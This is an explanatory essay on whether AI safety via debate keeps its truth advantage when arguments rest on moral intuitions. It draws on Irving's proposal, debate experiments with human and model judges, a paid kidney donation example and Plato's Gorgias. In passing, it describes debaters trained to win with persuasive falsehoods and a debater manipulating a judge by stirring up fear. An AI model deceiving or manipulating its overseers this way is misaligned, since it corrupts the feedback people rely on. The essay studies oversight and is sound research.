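# Does truth keep its advantage in AI debate when the premises are moral intuitions?

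## How AI debate works and why lies are supposed to lose

AI debate is a method for training AI systems in which two systems argue for their answers to a question before a human judge, whose verdict determines the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more or reason better than they do. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want.

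Much alignment training depends on human feedback, in which a person judges whether a system's output is good. This works as long as the person can recognise a good result. Someone who cannot do a backflip can still tell when a robot has done one. Some answers, however, contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may itself be wrong, and then someone has to point out that mistake too. In debate, two systems keep criticising each other's arguments until the person knows enough to judge the answer.

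The method depends on a supposed refutation advantage, meaning that exposing a falsehood should be easier than defending one, so honest debaters should tend to win. This is plausible for questions of fact, because a false claim about the world usually conflicts with some other fact. Moral arguments often end in a judgement that some act is simply wrong or that one consideration outweighs another. Does the true or better-supported side still have an advantage when an argument rests on such a judgement?

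### The game

In the simplest version, two debaters, Alice and Bob, receive the same question and each state an answer. Their answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one debater's win is the other's loss), and each learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

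In training, the debater plays against a copy of itself, the method that produced very strong programs for chess and Go. People are slow and expensive judges, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, a user can ask a debater a question and take its opening answer without running the debate, because a debater that plays well should open with the answer it could best defend.

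The rules do not require either debater to lie. Both may argue for the same answer, and if truth is the winning strategy, both should want to. But the judge's verdict is the reward's only measure of truth, so if judges reward persuasive falsehoods, training will produce them. The paper's central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," therefore matters a great deal. Irving and colleagues present it as something to test in each setting. Where it holds, they hope that play will settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, with both debaters telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

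Irving and colleagues illustrate why lies might lose with a game in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The debaters may say anything, but each may reveal one pixel of the real image. Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. Bob, who is lying, explains the green as a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie forces Bob to tell another, and the dispute narrows to a single pixel, which Alice reveals. The honest side usually won in informal play, but this is weak evidence, because people find it hard to invent detailed lies quickly and a trained system might not.

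The one formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. When it saw six random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six, and the liar had to name its false digit beforehand, the honest side won 88.9% of the games. With four pixels the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and could win with any wrong answer from the judge, the honest side's share fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

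According to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post announcing the work, the honest side wins because an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. The experiment also guaranteed that all the evidence was genuine, since debaters could not forge pixels.

Later tests with language models also used questions with settled answers. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes an Anthropic experiment in which two models that had read a science fiction story debated comprehension questions about it before a judge model that had not read it. With debaters trained to be persuasive, the judge chose correctly 76% of the time, against 54% without a debate. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected that such questions have clearly right and wrong answers,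 whereas others are "very gray". Researchers have since tested debate on moral dilemmas, but the original case for it comes from questions with settled answers.

### One line of argument for a whole tree

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the express passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins.

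This exchange leaves out nearly everything relevant to the choice, such as Bali's nicer beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers and the difference in flight times. All the possible statements, replies and replies to replies form a tree. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree, which is too large to show to anybody, so the judge sees a single path through it. That path is still informative because Alice wanted to win and so picked the objection to Bali that she thought Bob would find hardest to answer. If that objection fails, the others would probably have failed too.

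*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) follows another path through the same tree. Alice objects that Bali is far too hot, Bob replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is warm in the summer, and Bob points out that it is January, so Alaska loses again. How much one path reveals about the whole tree depends on the debaters' skill. If Alice cannot foresee which lines of argument would win, the judge can learn little from her defeat about the lines she passed over.

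Two rules keep the path short. First, a debater who changes answers loses. If Alice had replied to Bali with "Hawaii", she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. Second, a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments. In competitive debating between people, by convention, leaving an argument unanswered counts against the speaker.

For moral questions, the most important part of this example is where the debate ends. It ends at a statement the judge can settle, because the losing debater then sees no further move worth making. That statement is the final premise of the argument, and here it concerns the speed of a passport office, which the judge can look up. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end the debate. The judge may have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening, having forgotten about passports, and then sure of Alaska after Alice's reply, not knowing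 about the express service. Irving and Askell hold that a useful debate needs some checkable facts. They give the example of a coin that both debaters have seen and the judge has not, where arguing over whether it landed heads would not help the judge find out.

The longer version of the holiday debate ends with a different kind of premise, that the judge prefers being too hot to being too cold. No office can confirm this, but none needs to, because the judge is the authority on their own tastes. It is far less clear whether a judge has similar authority over right and wrong.

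### The comparison with PSPACE

Irving and colleagues support their hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast, simple computer program. The program can answer only easy questions by itself, harder ones if one strong system gives it a solution to check, and any problem in PSPACE if two strong systems hold a long debate in front of it. PSPACE is the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below some enormous number. Alice states the total, and also the total for the lower half of the range. If her overall total is false, the total for one of the two halves must be false too, and Bob says which. She splits that half in turn, and so on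 until a single number remains, which the program tests. The result assumes debaters who play perfectly and a judge who makes no errors, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. Later work found that a dishonest argument can be too long to refute even when the opponent knows it is wrong.

### Three ways to refute a claim

A debater can refute an opponent by exposing a false factual claim, an invalid step in the argument, or a conflict with something the opponent or the judge already accepts. The judge has to do something different to assess each one.

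To catch a false factual claim, the judge has to check it. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving describes a debate about quantum computers in which a liar misdefines a technical term. The opponent points to the correct definition on Wikipedia, and the debate ends once the judge reads it.

To catch an invalid step, the judge has to follow an inference. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. The judge hears that one construction is the "left adjoint" of another, that the other construction is unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Without knowing what a left adjoint is, the judge can still see that the first construction must be unique too. A debater who accepts the three statements but denies the conclusion has lost. Irving and colleagues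 expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether people really are good at checking inferences that use words they don't understand.

A conflict requires the judge to notice that two things cannot both be true. Alice pointed out a conflict when she asked why there was no green above the supposed blade of grass. But a conflict shows only that at least one of the two things is false. Bob lost because one side of this conflict rested on a pixel that nobody could dispute.

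### Intuitions, principles and weighings

A moral intuition is a judgement about what is right, wrong, better or worse that seems correct to a person without being inferred from other beliefs. This definition follows McMahan's *Moral Intuition* (2013). In his example, a person who thinks of torturing a cat sees that it would be wrong without working this out from anything else. An intuition can be slow to form, because a complicated case can take a long time to understand. It can also be mistaken. McMahan points out that people's intuitions differ, that people come to reject some of their own, and that some clearly come from prejudice or self-interest.

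In *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of his book *Ethical Intuitionism*, Huemer describes an intuition as the way something seems to a person before any reasoning, whether or not the person goes on to believe it. One of his examples is that enjoyment is better than suffering. He does not consider it an intuition that the United States should not have gone to war in Iraq in 2003, even for people who find that obvious, because the view depends on beliefs about casualties and weapons. Much of what passes for moral disagreement is about views like this one, which depend on many facts that can be checked.

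A principle is a general statement about which acts or outcomes are right or good, or about what makes them so. People often arrive at principles by looking for what their intuitions about cases have in common, and they test a principle by looking for a counterexample, a case where it implies a verdict that seems wrong. Weighing means reaching a verdict by comparing the strength of the considerations on each side, and it usually involves intuition too. Huemer's example is whether it is right to kill many people to depose a tyrant. Two people may agree on how many would die and how bad the tyrant is, but disagree about which matters more.

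McMahan's remarks about killing can be used to construct a small moral debate. It seems worse to kill a dog than a mouse, apparently because the dog loses more by dying. Suppose Alice turns this into a general principle that killing is worse the more the victim loses. Bob replies that it seems no less wrong to kill an old person with few years left than to kill someone in the prime of life. He has found a conflict between her principle and a judgement that she or the judge accepts. He has not found a factual error or an invalid step, since he and Alice agree about how many years each victim loses, and her principle does imply the verdict he objects to. Alice can restrict her principle to animals, or she can keep it and reject the intuition about the old person. The conflict alone doesn't settle whether the principle or the intuition is false.

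The same holds whenever the final premise is an intuition. By definition, nobody inferred it, so it contains no step to attack, and if the case is invented, the debaters stipulate its facts. The only way left to refute the intuition is to show a conflict. Facts can still matter through debunking, which means arguing that an intuition deserves less trust because of what causes it. But the judge must then also accept that causes of that kind make an intuition untrustworthy.

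Critics of intuition also argue that we can check a moral intuition only against other intuitions, but can check a table by touching it. Huemer replies that all checking compares one appearance with another. In a well-known visual illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal. A ruler corrects the impression, but its reading is also an appearance, which people trust because it seems more reliable than a glance. We can likewise compare conflicting moral intuitions, and he would give more weight to those that are clearer, simpler, more widely shared and less open to bias. If he is right, a conflict between intuitions need not end in a draw. But his advice is for a person thinking alone and in good faith, whereas a judge in a debate sees intuitions that two opponents have chosen and ordered to suit themselves.

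McMahan thinks that no existing moral theory can serve as the standard for testing moral intuitions. People let physics overrule their common sense because physical theories explain, predict and give control over nature. Moral theories have no comparable record, and philosophers do not agree on what would justify one. So a judge will often trust a strong intuition over a moral theory that a debater cites against it.

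A refutation advantage in these debates would therefore need some other source. OpenAI's explanation of the digit results suggests that it might come from false moral claims conflicting with more intuitions, or stronger ones, than true claims do. That is a conjecture about people's moral judgements, and an experiment with pixels provides no evidence for or against it.

### The doubts of the authors

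Irving and colleagues anticipated some of this. They write that people can easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs yet doubt that it works for complex moral questions, and they ask whether people can be argued out of mistaken moral sentiments. They suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias and measuring whether the bias shrinks as a debate grows from one step to two or three.

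Irving and Askell give a concrete example of this idea. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigned white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name significantly affected the chance of a response, although the résumés were otherwise identical. One could ask judges whether to call an applicant back, then add a few steps of debate in which a debater may point out that the name is influencing their answer. Nobody needs to know whether the applicant deserves the job, because most people agree that the name should not affect the answer. In the interview, Irving also describes a possible failure, in which a debater wins by subtly using the name to stir up fear in the judge.

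It is a good test of whether debate can bring a judge's verdict into line with a principle the judge already holds. The honest debater can point to a conflict between the two, and the judge knows which should give way. The test would not show what happens when the judge sincerely holds the mistaken principle, or when two of the judge's principles conflict.

Belief bias is the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Irving and colleagues ask whether any argument of Bob's can succeed if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes. Their remedies include choosing better judges, training them, and taking a majority vote of several. Irving and Askell are cautious about majority votes because voting makes a group of fairly good judges better but a group of fairly bad judges worse. They think of debate as a similar amplifier, and guess that it may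 work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail below it. Researchers can look for this threshold on factual questions by comparing verdicts with known answers, but contested moral questions usually have no known answers to compare against.

Debate may also be poorly suited to judgements that combine several lines of evidence, because a debate follows only one. Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but they do not know whether it works in general. When an argument rests on many weak pieces of evidence, debaters could state their confidence in each, so that an opponent can attack a piece only if its strength has been overstated.

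The weight of a moral consideration may well depend on what else is true of the case. In McMahan's examples, the size of the victim's loss affects how wrong it is to kill an animal but seems not to affect how wrong it is to kill a person. If weight does depend on the case in this way, a debater who shows that a consideration is weak on its own has not shown that it is weak in combination with the others.

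A debate may also never settle. If each new statement swings the judge to the other side, even at the end, the verdict depends on who spoke last. Irving and colleagues say that debate is not working in that case, and that one can detect this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. The risk seems greater when a debater can always answer one intuition with another. The dispute about passports ends once someone mentions the express service, but a debater can answer an intuition about the old person with another case in which age does seem to matter.

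Debaters can also admit ignorance. The judge should reward a debater who successfully argues that a question cannot be answered with confidence. In the holiday debate, Alice could claim that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. In the interview, Irving applies this to ethics: where people disagree too much to answer reliably, "we don't know yet" ought to be a winning answer. He adds that this assumes the world can safely postpone such decisions. Winning this way also has to be hard, because debate would answer nothing if a debater could always win by pleading ignorance. On moral questions, that plea will often sound reasonable.

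### What "the right answer" means

Calling a moral sentiment wrong assumes a standard of correctness. That standard could be moral fact, which holds whatever anyone thinks of it, or it could be what the judge would accept after full reflection, with every relevant fact known, every bias pointed out and unlimited time to think. Irving and Askell distinguish training AI to identify what people consider good from training it to identify what is objectively good. They take no side on whether anything is objectively good, and say that objective good is in any case not available as a training target. They use a term from moral philosophy, reflective equilibrium, for people's considered judgement after such reflection.

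Irving says in the interview that debate is meant as a practical stand-in for this, since nobody can think for a thousand years. But he would reject a reflective equilibrium that recommended locking in today's values for good, and he thinks that choosing the wrong person to reflect could be disastrous. He and Askell also doubt whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from a messy combination of brain processes.

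The refutation advantage means something different on each reading. If there are moral facts, a judge's intuitions are evidence about them. That evidence could be misleading throughout, and then an honest debater might lose to an opponent who agrees with everybody's mistakes, no matter how long the judge had reflected. If the right answer is what the judge would accept on reflection, the judge's intuitions help determine it, but only those that would survive reflection, and the participants in a short debate have to anticipate which ones will. Two judges might then have different right answers to the same question, so a debater who is honest before one judge could be mistaken before the other. Whether truth keeps its advantage is an open question on both readings, and researchers can study it without deciding between them.

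## Paying kidney donors: moral claims that rest on facts

The dispute over paying kidney donors is a useful test of the refutation advantage because it mixes factual claims with others that no evidence could settle. A healthy person can donate one kidney and live with the other. When Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019) published *Paying for Kidneys?*, about 95,000 patients in the United States were waiting for a kidney. They waited around four and a half years on average, during which they were on dialysis, a treatment that does the kidneys' work. A 1984 law forbids Americans to pay donors, and Iran is the only country that allows payment.

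Suppose Alice argues before a judge that a public agency should pay people who donate a kidney, and Bob argues that it should not. Alice says that payment would bring in more donors and save patients who now die waiting. Bob replies that payment would deter people who now donate for free, so patients would gain little. Alice cites evidence that rewards increase donation. Bob says that even so, the sellers would be poor, and nobody should risk their health for money. Alice points out that miners do this every day and that Bob doesn't want to ban mining. Bob answers that miners sell their labour, while selling an organ is degrading because it means selling part of yourself.

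Whether payment raises the number of transplants or drives out unpaid donors is a factual question. The judge needs no evidence about kidneys to see that Bob's objection about risk, as he stated it, also condemns mining, because that is a matter of logic. The claim that selling an organ degrades the seller is a moral intuition, so Alice can only challenge it by looking for a conflict with something else that Bob or the judge accepts. Her own case also rests on an unstated moral intuition, that saving patients matters more than whatever is bad about the sale.

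### Does payment bring in more donors?

Richard Titmuss, a British social policy researcher, made the best-known argument that payment drives out gifts. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), he compared Britain, where people donated blood unpaid, with the United States, where many sold it. He concluded that paying for blood discourages people from giving it and makes the supply less safe.

Economists later tested the claim on real donors. In Sweden, Mellström and Johannesson (2008) offered some people about seven dollars to become blood donors. The offer made no significant difference among men, but it cut the supply of women donors by almost half. The drop disappeared when people could give the money to charity. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2012) studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and found that drives offering rewards attracted more donors, especially when the rewards were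 valuable. However, much of the increase came from donors who switched from nearby drives that offered no rewards.

So if Bob says that rewards always drive donors away, Alice can refute him. It is much harder to draw conclusions about kidneys from blood donation, because the body replaces lost blood within weeks, while giving a kidney means surgery and a permanent loss. How people respond to a gift card is also a poor guide to what they would do for $30,000.

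Both debaters would therefore turn to Iran. Its surgeons carried out only 112 kidney transplants between 1967 and 1985, according to *How a compensated kidney donation program facilitates the sale of human organs*. *Iranian model of paid and regulated living-unrelated kidney donation* reports that the country set up a regulated programme in 1988 and had eliminated its waiting list by 1999. By the end of 2005 its surgeons had carried out more than 19,600 kidney transplants, over three quarters of them from living donors unrelated to the patient.

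Alice could present this as an enormous effect of payment. Bob could reply that the earlier period included a revolution, economic sanctions and most of an eight-year war with Iraq, and that Iran had very few transplant facilities. The war ended in August 1988, the year the programme began, so nobody can tell from the totals how much of the rise came from payment. Bob could also dispute the claim about the waiting list. Some opponents of payment call it false, and say that a patient with kidney failure is more likely to get a transplant in the United States than in Iran. If Alice has relied on that claim, she may lose the exchange even though payment did bring in donors.

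The sellers' health is also a factual question. *Challenges and Opportunities in the Supply of Living Kidney Donation* cites reports that 60% of paid donors in Iran describe bad health afterwards. A judge would want to know how many unpaid donors say the same.

Iran has also come to rely less on paid living donors. Moeindarbari and Feizi defend the Iranian system in *Kidneys for Sale* (2022), a study of the paid market in the city of Mashhad. They write that parliament approved donation from deceased donors in 2000 and that these donors now provide more than half of transplants. *20 Years Iranian Experience of Organ Donation* (Nobakht Haghighi, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same shift.

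Evidence from elsewhere is limited. In a commentary on the Mashhad study, Jackson, Haugen and Segev (2022) point out that most earlier estimates of the effect of payment came from asking people what they would do in hypothetical cases. A careful judge who had heard all this might conclude that payment would probably bring in some more donors, but that nobody knows how many. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits such uncertainty, but here the admission would leave the main factual premise unsettled.

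### Does the objection condemn too much?

Alice can test Bob's principles without any of this evidence. Elias and colleagues quote opponents of payment who hold that life and liberty should not have a monetary price. If Bob says this, Alice can reply that hospitals charge for the transplant operation and pay the surgeon, so his principle would make paid surgery wrong too. Few judges would accept that, so Bob has to narrow his principle.

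Perhaps he now says that nobody should sell a part of the body. Alice mentions people who sell their hair. Bob narrows the principle again, to parts that don't grow back. Each of Alice's replies refutes the principle Bob stated, since a judge can see that it has a consequence he rejects. But his final version covers little besides kidneys, and it gives the judge no reason to oppose selling them beyond the feeling that something is wrong with it. If the judge shares that feeling, and it never depended on the broader principles, refuting them doesn't remove it.

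Bob can do the same to Alice. If she says that adults may do whatever they like with their own bodies, he can ask whether a person may sell their remaining kidney, or their heart. She will probably retreat to a principle that only allows sales if the seller stays in reasonable health. Checking for consistency puts whichever debater has claimed too much at a disadvantage, and that may be the debater with the right answer.

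### How many verdicts depend on the number of transplants?

Elias and colleagues measured how much people's views on payment depend on its results. In late 2017 they surveyed 2,666 American adults online, in a sample that resembled the population in sex, age, race and education. Each respondent read about the current system and then about one of eight paid systems. These differed in whether donors received cash or something like tax credits, whether the amount was $30,000 or $100,000, and whether a public agency or the patient paid. The respondent then chose between the paid system and the current one five times, each time assuming a different number of transplants a year. The numbers ranged from 19,000, roughly the number at the time, to 38,000, which would meet the whole need.

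Even if payment produced no extra transplants, 57% supported it, and about 70% did if it met the whole need. But most people gave the same answer however many extra transplants payment would produce, with about 46% always in favour and 21% always opposed. Another 18% opposed payment if it produced no extra transplants but came to favour it as the number rose, 4.5% moved in the opposite direction, and 11% showed no clear pattern.

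If judges resemble these respondents, the 18% is a first estimate of how many a factual refutation could move. Suppose Bob has persuaded 100 judges that payment would bring in no extra kidneys, and Alice then proves that it would meet the whole need. She would gain about 18 judges and lose four or five. A smaller correction would move fewer. The smallest increase in the survey was enough for nearly 40% of the respondents who switched to supporting payment, or about seven judges in 100.

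When the patient paid, support rose from 49% to 63% as transplants increased, so the factual dispute could decide a majority vote. When a public agency paid, support rose from 64% to 77%, so payment had a majority throughout. According to the American Economic Association's *Paying for kidneys* (2019), the most popular system had an agency give donors $30,000 in a form such as tax credits or loan repayment.

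Who paid made a difference of about 15 points, as much as a very large increase in transplants. The main worry was that letting patients pay would be unfair to other patients. Alice can answer this without disputing the judge's sense of fairness, because she proposed that an agency pay. In the survey's version of that system, kidneys went to patients by medical urgency, biological match and time on the waiting list, so rich patients could not buy their way to the front.

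The estimate of 18% could be too high. Elias and colleagues asked a random half of the respondents to rate the systems on six moral principles, including exploitation, fairness and human dignity, before each choice. In this half, 15.4% came to support payment as transplants increased, compared with 19.6% in the other half, and more people opposed payment throughout. A judge who has just heard Bob talk about degradation is probably more like the respondents who gave moral ratings.

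It could also be too low, because the survey never included a paid system that reduced the number of transplants. That omission matters to Bob, because the strongest form of Titmuss's argument implies that payment would have this effect. Some of the 46% who favoured payment at every transplant number in the survey might stop supporting it if it led to more deaths.

The answers were hypothetical, but they seem to reflect real convictions. Elias and colleagues offered respondents an extra dollar for letting the researchers give a dollar to a foundation that supports wider compensation for donors. Of the respondents who opposed payment throughout, 21.4% agreed, compared with 42.9% of the others.

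The moral ratings also make it harder to separate facts from intuitions. Among people who came to accept payment, moral concerns about it fell as the number of transplants rose, but among those who always opposed it, the concerns hardly changed. So a judge who calls payment an affront to dignity may be expressing a fixed intuition or, in part, a belief that payment would do little good. Alice could find out by asking what the judge would think if payment saved thousands of people.

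### Do judges get disputed facts right?

Elias and colleagues told respondents how many transplants to assume, but a debate judge has to decide which side to believe, often with a view already formed. In experiments before 2025, debate helped judges mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and it gave no consistent benefit otherwise.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Of the 68 American judges, half held mainstream views and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. The researchers compared debate with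 consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Judges answered before and after each session, and there were 448 sessions of each type.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream and sceptical judges each gained about seven points from debate. The paper's main figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, differ from this because they compare final accuracy under debate with final accuracy under consultancy. The gap for sceptics was not statistically significant. The comparison somewhat favours debate because all 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

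Only AI models judged the climate claims. Their accuracy fell sharply when a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer, and debate gave steadier results. This is weaker evidence about how people with strong views on climate would respond.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. One example is whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research into them. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three short turns each. The five experiments had 507 human judges, and each judge saw only one debate or consultancy session. Before the session, judges said what they believed about the general topic, for instance whether supersonic aircraft exist, and Carro and colleagues sorted them by whether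 that belief was right.

| Human judges | Debate: correct before and after | Consultancy: correct before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Right belief about the topic | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
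| Wrong belief about the topic | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

The overall gain from debate in the 2026 experiment was statistically significant. About 21% of judges moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and only 4% moved the other way. Under consultancy, roughly as many judges moved in each direction, but judges became much more confident. This is what one would expect if falsehoods are easier to refute than to defend.

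The result is still modest. The judges started below the 50% that guessing would give, so some of the rise may be a drift back towards chance. With only 92 judges, their final score of 57.6% is also hard to distinguish from guessing. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and had no experts check them, and some are open to argument. For example, they count it as true that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs.

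Model judges did less well. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, which left debate little room to help. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a false belief about the topic, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% correct to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse. The results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests, since some models did improve. They matter for training because Irving and colleagues proposed having a model judge most of the debates. Rahman and colleagues had found that models playing the part of particular people judged debates better than those people did, getting 78.5% correct, so the choice of model and questions seems to make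 a large difference.

### How much of the advantage is left

In the 2026 experiment, debate corrected about 35% of the judges who started with a wrong answer. Among mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment, it corrected about 43%. If all 18 of the judges in 100 whose verdict depends on the number of transplants started with a false belief about it, and debate corrected them at similar rates, the factual debate would change roughly six to eight verdicts on payment. The number would probably be lower in practice, because some of the 18 would have the facts right from the start and the evidence about kidneys is much less conclusive than the evidence about cloth masks. It could be higher if payment turned out to reduce donations, for the reason given above.

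Truth does seem to have an advantage on the factual premises, then, but this affects the moral verdict only of the few judges for whom those facts are decisive. Nobody has measured what the argument about mining would add. It could persuade judges who oppose payment because of a general principle about risk, but it would not persuade those who simply find selling a kidney degrading.

Experimenters cannot easily test the remaining premises in the same way. Carro and colleagues avoided subjective questions because a change in a judge's opinion would not show better judgement. About two thirds of respondents to the kidney survey gave the same verdict whatever the number of transplants. To change the verdicts of judges like these, a debater would have to challenge their views on degradation or the value of the lives saved.

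## Socrates and Polus: refuting someone from what they concede

Alice used Bob's own beliefs against him when she pointed out that his objection to risky kidney sales also applied to mining. In Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC, Socrates attempts something more ambitious. He tries to show Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, that Polus's own beliefs commit him to the opposite of what he has just said about injustice.

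Polus thinks that suffering injustice is worse for oneself than doing it. His example is Archelaus, who became king of Macedonia by murdering his uncle, his cousin and a half-brother of about seven. Polus implies that nearly anyone would gladly take Archelaus's place. Socrates replies that wrongdoers are wretched, and more wretched if they escape punishment. Polus says sarcastically that the second claim will be even harder to refute than the first. Socrates answers that refuting it is impossible, "for the truth is never refuted" (473b).

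Socrates is right, in one sense, that the truth is never refuted. A valid argument from true premises cannot have a false conclusion, so nobody can soundly refute a truth. An audience may still believe that someone has, and Socrates knows this, because he has just said that many reputable false witnesses can crush a man in a law court. So when Polus invites him to ask anyone present what they think, he refuses. The only witness he wants is Polus, who is therefore both opponent and judge, since he defends the thesis and decides whether to accept each step against it.

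### The argument step by step

At the start, Polus believes that suffering wrong is worse than doing it, that doing wrong is more shameful, and that a thing can be more shameful without being worse. These beliefs are consistent, so Socrates has to talk him out of the third.

The Greek word for "shameful" is *aischron*, which Plato's translator W.R.M. Lamb renders as "foul". Merlin CCC's *Paying the Penalty* (2023), a guide to this part of the dialogue, also gives "base", "disgraceful" and "ugly". The opposite, *kalon*, covers both the beautiful and the admirable. Socrates asks what makes things *kalon*. Polus agrees that a beautiful body is either useful for some purpose or pleasant to look at, and that the same goes for colours, sounds, laws and studies. Socrates infers that shameful things must be painful or bad. The argument then runs as follows:

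1. Doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
2. If one thing is more shameful than another, it is more painful, or worse, or both.
3. Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it.
4. So doing wrong is worse than suffering it.

Polus conceded step 1 immediately and finds step 3 obvious. Socrates adds that nobody would choose what is worse and more shameful over what is less so, and Polus agrees, "by this argument at least". Socrates then uses the same account of the *kalon* to argue that just punishment benefits the wrongdoer, since such punishment is admirable and plainly isn't pleasant. Polus calls the conclusion extraordinary. Socrates answers that it follows unless they overturn the earlier steps, which Polus doesn't try to do.

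Polus could have challenged step 2. Socrates supported it with a few examples, and Polus already thought doing wrong was a counterexample, being more shameful than suffering wrong but not worse.

### Two objections

Gregory Vlastos, a scholar of Greek philosophy, argued in *Was Polus Refuted?* (1967) that the argument equivocates, using a word in two senses. *Was Polus Refuted?* (2005), a blog post that borrows his title, lists this as one of the two most serious objections. When Socrates explains beauty, the relevant pleasure is that of the person looking, so a shameful act should be painful to witness. In step 3, however, he asks whether "those who do wrong are more pained than those who suffer it". If he had asked whether bystanders find it more painful to contemplate someone committing an injustice or someone enduring one, Polus might well have chosen the first. The pain would then explain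 why doing wrong is more shameful, and nothing would follow about which is worse.

The word "worse" causes a similar problem. An act may be shameful because it harms the victim or the city, but that is no reason to think it harms the person who does it.

In *challenge reiterated* (2005), a contributor to the same online discussion denies that Socrates equivocates and thinks it more important that Polus agreed to the premises. That is a fair defence of Socrates if his aim was to beat Polus, but it is less useful to a judge who wants to know whether the conclusion is true. An equivocation is an invalid step that a judge can often see once somebody points it out, so a more skilful opponent than Polus would have made this argument much less effective.

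After Polus gives up, Callicles rejects step 1. He says that Polus conceded it only because he was "ashamed to say what he thought". Callicles argues that doing wrong is shameful only by convention, because the weak majority made the laws and hand out praise and blame to restrain the strong. He says that whatever is worse is more shameful by nature, and that suffering wrong is worse. He can therefore accept step 2 and still hold Polus's original thesis without contradicting himself.

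His complaint matters for AI debate even if he is wrong about justice. A judge may also agree to a moral premise because denying it would be embarrassing, especially if other people will read the verdict. A debater who relied on such premises could win without using anything the judge believes.

### What a contradiction proves

Once Polus has agreed to everything, Socrates asks whether his own claim has been proved true (479e). In *The Socratic Elenchus* (1983), Vlastos returned to the question of how it could have been proved. "Elenchus", from the Greek for refutation, refers to Socrates's way of examining people. *Socratic Philosophizing* (Wolfsdorf 2012), a survey of the scholarship that followed, describes the pattern. Someone asserts a thesis, Socrates gets them to agree to other premises and to agree that these imply the thesis is false, and he concludes that it is false. But he has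 proved only that the thesis and the premises cannot all be true. Polus could keep his thesis and give up step 1 or step 2.

Socrates sometimes acknowledges the choice. Potter (1993) points out in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* that Socrates asks in the *Protagoras* which of two conflicting statements they should give up, then drops the one Protagoras had proposed without saying why. The philosopher Donald Davidson argues in *Plato's Philosopher* that because some of our beliefs are almost certainly false and we don't know which, making them consistent "may as easily reduce as increase our store of knowledge".

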